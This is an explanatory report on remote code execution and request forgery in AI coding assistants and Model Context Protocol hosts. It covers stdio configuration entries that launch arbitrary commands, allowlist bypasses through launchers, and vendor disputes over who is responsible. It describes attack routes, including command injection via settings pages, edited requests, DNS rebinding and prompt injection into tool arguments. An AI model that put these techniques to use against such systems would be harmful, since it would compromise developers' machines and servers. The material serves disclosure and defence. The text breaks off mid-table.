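# Remote code execution and server-side request forgery in AI coding assistants and the Model Context Protocol

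## How do AI coding assistants connect to tools, and what can go wrong?

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write, explain and change software. Early assistants only suggested the next few lines of code. Current ones, such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, also open files, run commands in a terminal and fetch web pages, normally under the developer's user account. Unless the developer confines the assistant to a sandbox (a restricted environment), it can read or delete whatever the developer can, including source code, stored passwords and the keys to company servers.

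A language model only takes in and produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions, and each kind of action available to the model is called a tool. Assistants usually connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and has listed Cursor, Visual Studio Code, ChatGPT and Gemini among its adopters, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by the protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP developer kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly,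 but use has clearly grown fast.

### Host, client and server

MCP has three components: hosts, servers and clients. The host is the AI application, here the coding assistant, although security writers often use "host" to mean a machine. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to a host, and it may run on the developer's own machine or a remote one. Each MCP client runs inside the host and connects to a single server, so an assistant that uses a database server and an issue-tracker server runs two clients.

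The design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for most of the security work. The host controls which connections clients may make, handles user consent and keeps servers apart, so that no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes the remaining trust between host and server as mutual. The host trusts the server to keep each tool's effects within bounds, and the server trusts that the arguments it receives come from an authorised host that has vetted them. Syed wrote that both assumptions are frequently violated in practice. The second is weak because a language model composes the arguments, and anyone who can influence what the model reads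 can influence them.

### One harmless tool call, step by step

In *Tools* (2026), the Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. Suppose a developer installs a small weather server on a laptop and wants the coding assistant to use it.

The developer first adds a configuration entry that specifies which MCP server the host should use. For a server on the same machine, the entry contains a command with the program to start, its arguments, and perhaps a setting such as an access key for a forecasting service. For a remote server, it contains a web address instead.

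When the assistant loads the entry, the host creates a client, and the client runs the command, which starts the weather server as a process. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a plain text format that lets one program call a named function in another and receive the result.

Until July 2026, every connection opened with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version and supported features, and the server replied with its own. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the public internet, still described the protocol this way. The current version of the specification, 2026-07-28, has no handshake. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's features, and a client may send an optional `server/discover` request to learn a server's abilities in advance (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).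 *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) says developers had asked for the change to make servers more reliable and easier to scale. Older servers remain in use, so a client that supports both generations should probe a local server with `server/discover` and fall back to `initialize` if the server does not recognise the request. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

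Next, the client requests the list of tools. The weather server returns one entry containing the tool's name, a short description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema specifying one required text input, `location`, for a city name or zip code. The host adds the entry to the model's context, which is all the text the model can use when generating its next words. The model relies mostly on the description to decide whether the tool suits a task.

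The developer then asks about the weather in New York. The model matches the question to the tool's description and writes a call to `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. Nothing has happened outside the host yet, because the model has only produced text. The host may show the call to the developer and wait for approval. The client then sends the call to the server, which does whatever its author programmed. A typical weather server would put the city name into a request to a forecasting service. The server returns a line of text, "72°F and partly cloudy". The client passes that text to the model, which reads it alongside the developer's question and writes a reply.

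Approval is the weakest step in this process, because the specification only recommends it. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, there "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In standards documents, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so an assistant that calls some tools without asking can still conform. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), added that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or its access to data without fresh approval. The agency's example of how a server's use can change is also a weather server, which someone deploys without restrictions because it is trivial and later repurposes to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at a location.

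The weather call started a program using a command from the configuration entry and sent a network request using content from the model's output. An attacker who supplies the command can choose what runs, and one who supplies the content can influence the request.

### Two transports

The MCP specification defines two standard methods for carrying messages. The messages mean the same thing either way, but each method exposes a developer to different risks.

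The weather server used the standard input-output (stdio) transport, in which the client starts the server as a local process and exchanges messages with it over its input and output streams. The server therefore runs under the developer's identity and can access the developer's files and environment settings. As Padilla noted, remote machines cannot connect to it. However, outsiders can still influence what the server does, because it acts on arguments that a model wrote after reading, for example, a web page or a stranger's bug report.

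Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), each message must occupy one line, neither side may write anything but valid MCP messages to the server's input and output, and the client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly. None of these rules limits which command a client may launch. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a separate guidance page, requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command in full and obtain explicit approval before running it. It recommends, but does not require, running the command in a sandbox. Researchers and the protocol's maintainers disagree about whether this arrangement is a flaw in the protocol or a matter for the products that use it.

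In the HTTP transport, the client connects over the network to a server that its operator has already started. The server has the operator's privileges, such as those of a company's cloud account. Many clients can connect to it at once, and they need not be AI assistants. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from the web security company PortSwigger, treats an MCP server as a web API (an interface through which programs call other programs) that is open to any client that can send it requests. An attacker who can reach such a server can call its tools directly, without tricking a model. Padilla pointed out that the popular hosting platforms give each server a public address and do not require a login themselves. By May 2026, the scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints.

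Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the Origin header, in which a web browser names the site that a request came from, and to refuse the request if the origin is present and invalid. It also recommends, but does not require, that servers authenticate every connection and that a server on a developer's own machine accept connections only from that machine. A local HTTP server can have the same privileges as a stdio server, but it listens on a network port, where other programs on the machine, and sometimes web pages in the developer's browser, can reach it. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends stdio for local servers.

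### The basic security terms

Remote code execution (RCE) lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, much as if they were sitting at the keyboard while the developer was logged in. The NSA warned that RCE can easily arise in MCP systems wherever a program executes user-supplied logic or code.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, many chat services fetch a preview of any link that a user posts. If the preview server is inside a company's internal network and an outsider posts the address of a page on that network, the server may fetch the page and show it to them.

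Attackers often aim such requests at the cloud metadata service, an address reachable from inside a cloud machine that can return that machine's temporary credentials. The service relies on where a request comes from to protect those credentials, and SSRF lets an attacker send a request from inside.

The obvious defence is to check each address before sending a request, but DNS rebinding can defeat this if the software looks up the domain name once for the check and again for the request. The attacker changes the address behind the name between the two lookups, so the request goes to a private address. Attackers can also use DNS rebinding against a browser. They make a web page's domain name point to the visitor's own machine after the page loads, which lets the page send requests to a local MCP server. The Origin check exists to stop this.

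Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page, for example, as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

Security researchers have an older name for this general pattern, the confused deputy. It means a program that has some authority and is manipulated into using it by someone who lacks that authority, such as a preview server tricked into fetching an internal page. The Model Context Protocol guidance uses the term more narrowly, for an attack involving an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. A user approves access once, and the browser stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a new client and sends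 the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access in the user's name.

Workspace trust is a user's decision to let a tool load and run what a folder contains, usually made in a dialog that appears when the user opens the folder. One click can authorise a lot, because a project folder may contain settings and scripts as well as code to read. With some assistants, it may also contain MCP configuration entries.

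In reports of these flaws, a CVE is a vulnerability's public identifier. For example, CVE-2025-49596 identifies an RCE flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. Analysts score a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale.

The user-interaction metric in a CVSS score records whether an attack needs someone other than the attacker to do something. Version 3.1 offers only "none" and "required". Version 4.0 splits "required" into "passive", for ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page, and "active", for a deliberate step such as accepting a security warning. The looser term "zero-click" describes an attack that needs no action by the victim beyond normal use, so it can cover flaws that version 4.0 scores as passive.

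### Routes from an attacker's data to a process or a request

*Security Best Practices* covers the routes below through configuration entries, packages, login addresses and local servers. The NSA and Syed describe the routes through tool arguments, and Padilla's survey covers direct calls to public servers.

| What the attacker controls | How it travels | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The command in a configuration entry | The client runs it to start a stdio server | Process launch |
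| The code of a server package | The developer installs the package and the client starts it | Process launch |
| Text that the model reads | The model copies it into a tool argument, and the server uses that argument in a command or as an address | Process launch or network request |
| A direct call to an open HTTP server | The server acts on the argument, with no model involved | Process launch or network request |
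| A web page in the developer's browser | DNS rebinding connects the page to a local HTTP server, whose tools it can call | Process launch or network request, depending on the tools |
| A login address from a malicious remote server | The client opens it through the system's command line | Process launch |
| Addresses in a malicious remote server's login details | The client fetches them while looking up how to log in | Network request |

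## How does the stdio transport turn a configuration entry into a running command?

The stdio transport starts a program before any message passes, and the configuration entry specifies which program. On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published research on what can happen when someone other than the developer can write the entry. The technical part, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, draws on more than thirty disclosures to the makers of AI products. Some of those products are coding assistants that run on a developer's own machine. Many others are web applications for building and running AI agents. These are also MCP hosts, but they run on a server that many people can reach, and any program they launch runs on that server.

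### From the entry to the process

Product makers can launch the program with the protocol's official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for Python, TypeScript, Java and other languages. Cantina's *how Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution*, a threat advisory from another security company, includes the source code. In the Python SDK, an application fills in a `StdioServerParameters` object with the program to start, a list of arguments, and optional environment settings, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. The TypeScript SDK has the same fields. Both SDKs pass these values to a function that creates a process.

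The configuration entry for the weather server might name Python as the program and the server's file as the argument. Somebody could replace Python with a standard utility that creates an empty file, and the argument with the filename `hello.txt`. The application would copy both values into the parameters. They would meet the Python SDK's requirements that the command be text and the arguments be a list of text. The client would then ask the operating system to start the utility, which would create `hello.txt` and exit almost at once.

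The client sends its first MCP message only after the utility has run. The utility does not support MCP and has already exited, so the client gets no reply and reports an error, but the file is still there. As OX Security described it, the SDK returns a working connection if the command produces an MCP server and an error if it does not, but the command has run either way. Someone who sees only the failed connection could easily assume that nothing happened.

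A client cannot ask a program whether it is an MCP server until the program is running, so changing the order would not solve this. Any check made before launch has to examine the command itself, for example by comparing it against a list of approved programs. The SDK code that Cantina quoted contains no such check.

OX Security and several vendors call the flaw command injection, which can be misleading. In ordinary command injection, an attacker hides a command in input that a program treats as data, such as a city name containing characters with a special meaning to the shell (the program that interprets typed commands). The TypeScript SDK starts the process without a shell, so those characters have no special effect. An attacker who controls the command field does not need them, because the field accepts the name of any program on the machine, so filters that look for suspicious characters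 would detect little.

### Who supplies the command

OX Security contrasted two uses of the same SDK object. In one, the developer writes the program and its arguments into the source code, while in the other, the code copies both from a user's input. The SDK behaves identically in both cases, but the first is safe because outside input cannot change the program or its arguments.

A developer who edits the configuration on a personal laptop could type the same command into a terminal, and it would run with the same privileges. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* compares launching a trusted local server to running any other command-line program the user has installed. It adds that local access is often the whole purpose of a stdio server, which may need the developer's files, code repositories or browser.

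On a shared server, one person supplies the command and a different account runs it. If an application copies a web form's contents into the stdio parameters, a visitor with no right to start programs on the company's server can run them with the application's privileges. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. On agent platforms, those privileges commonly include access to keys for model providers, databases and cloud accounts.

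According to Obsidian Security, stdio becomes a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can influence which process a more trusted environment starts, with no authorisation check, isolation or explicit approval in between. Cantina broke the same problem into three parts: code that launches whatever it receives, a route by which untrusted input reaches that code, and meaningful privileges for the resulting process. The first comes from the SDK and the other two from the product. Anthropic called the SDK's behaviour expected and left developers to check the input.

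Developers can easily overlook this route because frameworks add layers on top of the SDK. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, has an adapter that accepts the same kind of entry. The adapter code that Cantina quoted checks that a command and arguments are present, then passes them on. OX Security reported that FastMCP, another framework, also passes them on. A developer who builds a settings form on such a framework may never see the line that creates a process, and OX Security complained that nothing in the SDK warns them.

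The consent rule in the Model Context Protocol guidance also gives little protection here, because on a shared server the person approving the command may be the attacker who typed it.

### An open settings page: Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. Its settings page lets a user add MCP servers, including stdio servers, whose configuration entries specify a command. OX Security found that an attacker could add one without logging in, because Langflow gave a session token to anyone who opened the interface or requested one. The attacker could then send the token with a new configuration entry, and Langflow's server would run the command in that entry.

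The token came from a feature called automatic login, which signs in every visitor as a superuser (a user with full administrative rights) without a password. This makes sense on a developer's laptop, and OX Security noted that Langflow's makers designed it for local use. But the company also found more than 915 publicly accessible instances on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Shodan listings don't show whether owners left automatic login on, which was the default, so these instances are possible targets rather than confirmed ones.

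OX Security reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the maintainers before they acknowledged it on 18 March. OX Security's full list of findings, *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, gives no CVE for Langflow and describes all versions as affected. A fix came in the summer. On 31 July, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* disclosed CVE-2026-17623 and attributed it to improper validation of the command field in MCP server configurations. That description closely fits OX Security's finding, but the bulletin does not credit OX Security, so the link is inferred from the wording.

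IBM wrote that the attacker needs a low-privilege account and scored the flaw 8.8, whereas OX Security called it unauthenticated. The two descriptions are compatible because automatic login provides the account. IBM treated automatic login as a separate problem. IBM (2026) had already disclosed on 2 July that an attacker could take over a default installation by combining automatic login with a code-validation function, and it scored this combination 9.8.

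The July 31 bulletin also includes CVE-2026-9077, which allowed a logged-in attacker to bypass a restriction to local users and write MCP configuration entries into the settings files of code editors on the machine running Langflow. If a developer also used a coding assistant on that machine, the attacker could have added an entry to the assistant's configuration.

Chainlit, a framework for building chat applications, later had a flaw similar to Langflow's that let anyone run commands through the stdio transport without logging in. Version 2.12.0, released on 25 August 2026, fixed it. HOL's *CVE-2026-45018* notes that, unlike in Langflow, the MCP feature in Chainlit has been off by default since version 2.7.0, so the flaw affects only installations whose operators turned it on.

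### A logged-in user: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. Its flaw, CVE-2026-30623, had the same cause as Langflow's, but an attacker had to log in to exploit it. LiteLLM's two senior executives, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), explained in *Security Update* that the application passed the command field straight into `StdioServerParameters`. A user with permission to create MCP servers could therefore run commands on the machine hosting the gateway.

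LiteLLM could run an MCP server's command before the server was saved. It had two functions for previewing a server, one to test the connection and one to list the tools, and both had to start the server. Dholakia and Jaffer called them the easiest way to trigger a command without storing anything. The vulnerability in the previews has its own identifier, and OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

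How much a login requirement protects depends on who can get credentials. LiteLLM issues keys to its users, so an attacker would first have to obtain a valid key. Bisheng, another platform in OX Security's advisory, lets anyone register, so its login requirement offers almost no protection. In LibreChat, an open-source chat application, any registered user could create MCP servers by default. In January, three months before OX Security published, Brown (2026) reported in *LibreChat MCP Stdio Remote Command Execution* that a single request from such a user could run a command with full administrative rights inside the application's container (an isolated environment for running software). After OX Security's report, the same flaw received a CVE in the chatbot platform LangBot. Any logged-in LangBot user could add a stdio server with an arbitrary command, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54449*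 (2026).

LiteLLM's developers limited the command field to an allowlist of programs. The application now checks new and edited entries against this list, and checks again just before launch to catch entries that users stored in the database before the allowlist existed. The developers also restricted the two previews to administrators.

The restriction to administrators probably provides more protection than the allowlist, because the allowlist contains `npx`, `uvx`, `python`, `python3`, `node`, `docker` and `deno`, which are all designed to run other software. Obsidian Security similarly concluded that the fix still allows command execution but limits it to administrators.

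### A permitted program that starts another: Flowise and Upsonic

Allowlists have a poor record in this setting. The best-documented case is Flowise, an open-source visual editor for AI workflows with more than 52,000 stars on GitHub. In March 2025, its developers added a tool that let users supply their own MCP configuration. According to Obsidian Security, anyone who could create or edit a workflow (a "chatflow" in Flowise) could then run commands on the server, regardless of the limits the administrator had set on their role.

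Flowise's developers added a validation layer, on by default, that permitted only the commands `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` and `docker`. It also rejected dangerous file paths and special shell characters, and stopped users from changing certain critical environment settings.

The validation failed because the permitted programs are launchers, and a launcher's arguments determine which code it runs. For instance, `npx` fetches a JavaScript package and runs it. MCP servers often come as such packages, so an allowlist without `npx` would exclude many legitimate servers. Obsidian Security showed that an attacker could point `npx` at their own package, and OX Security found an argument that made `npx` run an ordinary system command. The first attack uses the feature normally but with a malicious package, which no check of the command's form can distinguish from a harmless one.

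Both findings became CVE-2026-40933. OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) gives a severity of 9.9 and lists version 3.1.0 as the fix. Flowise's developers also blocked the risky arguments. Obsidian Security had recommended isolating the processes or turning stdio off by default. It then tested version 3.1.2 and bypassed the new check too, using an environment setting that had the same effect as one of the blocked arguments. The company decided not to report this bypass, reasoning that reporting bypasses one at a time would lead only to endless cleanup.

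OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026), published on 13 August, describes further ways to bypass the validation with environment settings and arguments in every version before 3.1.3. The validation had gone through several rounds in well under two years, and each earlier round could be bypassed. Version 3.1.3 may have closed the remaining gaps, but given this history there is little reason to rely on it alone. Flowise's own cloud service avoided the problem by disabling stdio, and Obsidian Security advised people who run their own copies to disable it too if they do not need it.

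The developers told Obsidian Security that they wanted to limit what they knew to be bad without removing features that users might depend on. Blocking arguments had already disrupted some of the feature's intended uses. The attack is hard to block without restricting the feature because both consist of running code that a user has chosen.

The Flowise case also shows that a victim may only have to import a file. Flowise users export chatflows as files and share them, and a shared file can contain an MCP configuration. When a user imports one, the editor displays the chatflow and fills in a menu of the server's available tools. Flowise has to start the server to list its tools, so the command runs as soon as the chatflow appears. The user does not need to save or run anything, and Flowise shows no prompt. The attacker in this version needs no account, but has to get someone who has one to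 import the file.

Upsonic, a framework for building agents, had the same weakness. It allowed `npm` and `npx`, and OX Security used their arguments to run arbitrary commands (CVE-2026-30625). Upsonic's developers warned users about stdio configurations but did not fix the weakness.

Langflow had a related problem with `docker`, a permitted program that runs software in containers to isolate it from the host machine. According to IBM's bulletin (CVE-2026-17626), Langflow filtered out only some of the dangerous arguments for sharing disks and devices with a container, so logged-in attackers could use the others to remove that isolation and read or modify files on the host.

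An allowlist works better when it covers complete entries. Cantina recommended a catalogue in which the user picks an approved server and the platform looks up the command internally, and OX Security suggested something similar to Anthropic. The user then never supplies a program or an argument, but nobody can add a new server until an administrator has approved it.

### A transport missing from the interface: Letta and DocsGPT

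Letta is a platform for building agents with long-term memory. Its interface let users add MCP servers only over HTTP or an older network transport called SSE, so it appeared to offer no way to enter a command. OX Security read the source code and found that the server-side code still accepted a third transport, stdio. The researchers filled in the form for an HTTP server, pressed the button that tests the connection, and intercepted the request as it left their browser. They changed the transport to stdio and added a command, which Letta's production server ran.

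In its research summary, OX Security calls the same technique in DocsGPT, an assistant that answers questions about documents, a man-in-the-middle attack. That term normally means intercepting someone else's traffic, but here the attackers edit their own request, which is much easier and doesn't require another user to be online. Leaving an option out of the web interface doesn't stop an attacker from requesting it, because the interface runs on a computer the attacker controls. Only a check on the server can enforce the choice of transport.

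The mistake is easy to repeat because one application may accept MCP configurations in several places. Before version 2.10.0-lts, MaxKB, an open-source assistant for companies, did not check the transport type consistently. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54149* (2026), a logged-in user could import a tool file containing a stdio entry, and a chat that used the tool would then run the entry's command.

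### The October 2026 flaws in Langflow

On 28 October 2026, IBM disclosed four more flaws in Langflow. Two are rated 9.8 for severity and can be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. The flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), which quotes IBM's bulletin.

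The four flaws probably do not share the cause of the one that OX Security found. IBM described one of the four as an incomplete fix to a control on automatic login. It described another as code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", or listing tools. Taken alone, that phrase could fit the stdio launch, since listing a stdio server's tools started the command in Flowise.

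IBM's classification suggests that CVE-2026-110186 works differently from the July flaw in the command field. IBM filed the July flaw under operating-system command injection but filed CVE-2026-110186 under improper control of code generation. It had used the latter category for the earlier attack that combined automatic login with the code-validation function. In that attack, Langflow executed code that the attacker submitted directly, not a command from a configuration entry.

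Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, described a sequence that fits this reading. The attacker gets a superuser session through automatic login, then connects to Langflow's own MCP endpoint, where Langflow acts as a server and offers its workflows as tools. The attacker then creates or changes a workflow so that it contains custom Python code, and Langflow runs it. The public attack code, a module for the widely used attack-testing toolkit Metasploit, connects without credentials and lists the tools, but The Hacker News reported that it does not run any code on the server.

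The October flaws and OX Security's finding both involve automatic login, which OX Security used to get a token in January. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) recommends version 1.10.1 or later and includes IBM's July statement that the same weakness let any caller on the network obtain a long-lived superuser token. Trent wrote that the earlier fixes shortened the token's lifetime but that anonymous callers could still get one. Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default.

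An operator who upgraded to 1.11.0 to fix the command field was therefore still vulnerable. IBM offers no workaround for the October flaws. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) advised anyone whose instance had been open to the internet to treat the keys stored in it as compromised and replace them, since an attacker who has already copied a key can still use it after an upgrade.

### Patch status and disputed records

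The versions below are the published fixes as of early December 2026.

| Product | CVE for the stdio flaw | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2026-17623 | Fixed in 1.11.0 | IBM |
| Langflow, October flaws | Separate cause | Fixed only in 1.13.0 | The Hacker News |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 and CVE-2026-42271 | Fixed in 1.83.6-nightly and 1.83.7-stable | Dholakia and Jaffer |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 and CVE-2026-73601 | First fix in 3.1.0 was incomplete; later bypasses fixed in 3.1.3 | OSV |
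| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | No fix; warning from 0.72.0 | OX Security |
| Letta | None assigned | Fixed on the official hosted service; all self-hosted versions listed as affected | OX Security |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed on the official hosted service; self-hosted version 0.15.0 listed as affected | OX Security |

OX Security's summary of its research, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, lists DocsGPT as patched, but the company's fuller advisory confirms a patch only for the official website. Self-hosted copies may not be patched.

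The same two OX Security pages give different CVE numbers for Jaaz, an open-source AI application with a stdio flaw that attackers could reach over the network. The summary gives CVE-2026-33224, which it also assigns to Bisheng, while the advisory gives CVE-2026-30616. The official record supports the advisory, since the copies in Tenable's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) both name Jaaz 1.0.30. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) links the other number to Bisheng, although only in a provisional entry. The summary's number for Jaaz is almost certainly a copying error.

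INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) reproduces the text of LiteLLM's official record as published on 15 July, which names version 1.18.10. That version is far older than 1.74.2, the first that OSV lists for the preview flaw, and neither OX Security's advisory nor LiteLLM's own account mentions it. An operator who searched only for 1.18.10 could wrongly conclude that a newer, vulnerable installation was safe.

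The record also lists a score of 9.8 for the flaw, which is hard to reconcile with Dholakia and Jaffer's statement that an attacker needed a valid key. Under CVSS 3.1, an otherwise identical flaw that requires a low-privileged login scores 8.8, as Langflow's does. Flowise's flaw also requires a login, but it scores 9.9 because the assessors judged that the damage could spread beyond Flowise. Jaaz scores only 7.3 in Tenable's copy, even though the description includes a warning of full compromise. All four applications run a command that an attacker supplies, so the differences between their scores partly reflect the assessors' assumptions about logins and damage.

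## Is the stdio behaviour a flaw in the protocol or in the products that use it?

Langflow, LiteLLM, Flowise and Letta each needed a separate fix for the same basic problem. OX Security wants Anthropic to change the official SDKs so that product makers don't each have to find and fix the problem themselves, but Anthropic has declined. The two companies agree on what the code does but disagree about who should keep an outsider's command from reaching it.

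### The case for changing the SDKs

OX Security's argument starts from the number of developers who have to handle this safely. The official SDKs cover ten programming languages, and flyingpenguin's blog post on the research, *Ox Security Report*, gives a figure of more than 32,000 dependent code repositories. Any of those projects that accepts MCP configurations from outsiders needs its own check. According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), OX Security found that few developers had tried to filter the commands, and those who did had missed ways around their filters. OX Security also counts the 2025 flaw in MCP Inspector, the official testing tool from the protocol's own maintainers, as an instance of the same problem.

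OX Security says a single change would "instantly propagate protection to every downstream library and project". "Instantly" is too strong, because an application gets new SDK code only when its developers upgrade. Still, upgrading a library is much less work than designing a filter, and it would help developers who didn't know they needed one.

There may be many such developers. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, head of research at OX Security, said in bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that people often build these products with AI coding tools. If the AI doesn't question the underlying library, he argued, the developer won't either. Carter Rees, a vice president at the company Reputation, argued in VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* that when so many independent teams fail in the same way, it no longer makes sense to call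 it a developer's mistake.

### What Anthropic and the maintainers answer

Anthropic has said little in public. OX Security contacted the company on 7 January 2026. According to OX Security's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that the behaviour is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat noted on 1 May that this account comes from OX Security, that Anthropic had explicitly put only the word "expected" on the record, and that the company had not answered VentureBeat's questions. The fuller versions of the argument are therefore partly other people's reconstructions.

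In VentureBeat's reconstruction, the stdio transport exists to launch processes on the machine where it is configured. Anyone who can write the configuration already has authority to run commands there, so the transport gives them no new power. If the SDKs restricted the command, they would either stop legitimate servers from starting or move the attack into the server itself. A software developer commenting under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* explained that an attacker who supplies both the startup command and the program it starts can make the command look innocent and put the malicious code in the program.

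The first step of this argument holds on a developer's laptop but not on a shared server like Langflow's, where a stranger who opened the page could write a configuration entry. Under Anthropic's position, Langflow would still be responsible for checking those entries because it let strangers write them.

VentureBeat also mentions the more general defence that a protocol stops being universal once it restricts what people may execute. I find this the weakest part of the case.

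The specification already requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header. SEP-1024, a specification proposal from July 2025, also requires one-click installers to show the full command. Since the maintainers have imposed security rules before, the question is whether a rule for stdio would work.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* assumes that a stdio client and the server it launches may run with equivalent privileges. A hostile server can run any code once the client starts it, and a hostile client fully controls the server process, so the SDK does not defend either against the other. The policy adds that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs stdio servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. The maintainers treat a flaw that only lets one side crash or hang the other as an ordinary bug, unless an attacker can also reach the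 faulty code through a remote transport or use it to escape a sandbox.

This wording covers a hostile client and a hostile server, but not an attacker who supplies the command while controlling neither program, which is the situation in most of OX Security's cases. OX Security could also point to another line of the policy, which counts injection bugs in the official SDKs as vulnerabilities. The maintainers would presumably reply that the SDK ran exactly the command the application passed to it.

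### The other maintainers who rejected the reports

OX Security published a partial list of thirteen projects whose maintainers treated its findings as expected behaviour. The list includes Anthropic's protocol; frameworks and connecting software (LangChain's adapter, FastMCP, browser-use, an Amazon project and NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit); coding assistants (Gemini CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor); and the applications OpenHands, PromptFoo and Firebase Studio.

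Some maintainers said their system exists to let users run code. Others said they only provide the transport layer, so developers are responsible for their own security. A third reply was that the code runs in a sandbox, where it cannot reach other users' data. OX Security accepted that last claim but noted that an attacker could still use the sandbox to mine cryptocurrency, relay traffic or get free computing power.

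The replies that flyingpenguin quotes differ more than "by design" suggests. FastMCP's maintainers pointed to the MCP specification, under which stdio starts a process. LangChain's maintainers said that the application's author must validate untrusted input. Cursor's makers said that the user has to accept an edit to the MCP configuration file. Google did not defend the design in its reply about Gemini CLI, but called the behaviour a known issue with no fix planned in the near term.

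Each reply is reasonable for the layer it came from, but together they leave the decision to an application developer who may not know that the SDK starts a process, or to a user who may not understand what the edit will run. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival security gateway for agents, blamed shallow threat modelling, but this division of labour explains the outcome just as well.

### Smimite's objection

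Smimite, a developer of MCP software, raised a more careful objection in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Smimite accepted that the attacks work and matter, but attributed the vulnerability to hosts that pass untrusted input to the SDK. On this view, OX Security found "a realistic, high-impact integration failure pattern" around MCP, and calling it a flaw at the protocol's core goes too far.

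Smimite audited the MCP server that ships with CISO Assistant, a security-management product. That server never starts another server, so an attacker has no command field to fill. This is a counterexample to OX Security's statement that any developer building on Anthropic's MCP code inherits the exposure. Developers who only write servers, or whose applications launch one fixed command, do not inherit it.

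Smimite also objected that the official Python SDK was "notably absent" from the affected products, but this point is weaker. The module Smimite named, `mcp.server.fastmcp`, is for writing servers, while the SDK's client side starts the processes. OX Security names the official SDKs as the root of the problem, regardless of which products its table lists.

OX Security could concede that the bug is in the host and still argue for a change to the SDKs. Smimite lists the ways an untrusted entry can arrive: marketplace listings, shared project files, synchronised settings, and suggestions that an attacker plants through prompt injection. A host has to guard all of them, but every entry passes through the SDK function that launches the process, so a safeguard there could catch an entry that got past the host.

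Differences between hosts support Smimite's view, though. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that GitHub Copilot showed the user an explicit warning, whereas the coding assistant Windsurf let an attack run with no user action. Both support the same protocol, so the products' own choices made a difference.

The CVE records cannot show whether the flaw is in the protocol or the products. They name products, and Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes that the protocol has no CVE for this behaviour. However, the SDKs' maintainers assess reports against their own code, and the Model Context Protocol project assigns CVEs as part of that process, so a report that the maintainers reject as intended behaviour is unlikely to receive one.

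### Would the proposed changes have stopped the known attacks?

OX Security proposed three changes to how the SDKs launch a server. The table shows how each would apply to the known cases. Its last row covers server packages from public registries. OX Security submitted a harmless test entry that imitated a malicious one to eleven of these registries, and nine accepted it.

| Case | List of permitted commands | Flag marking unsafe use | Launch only from a manifest |
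|---|---|---|---|
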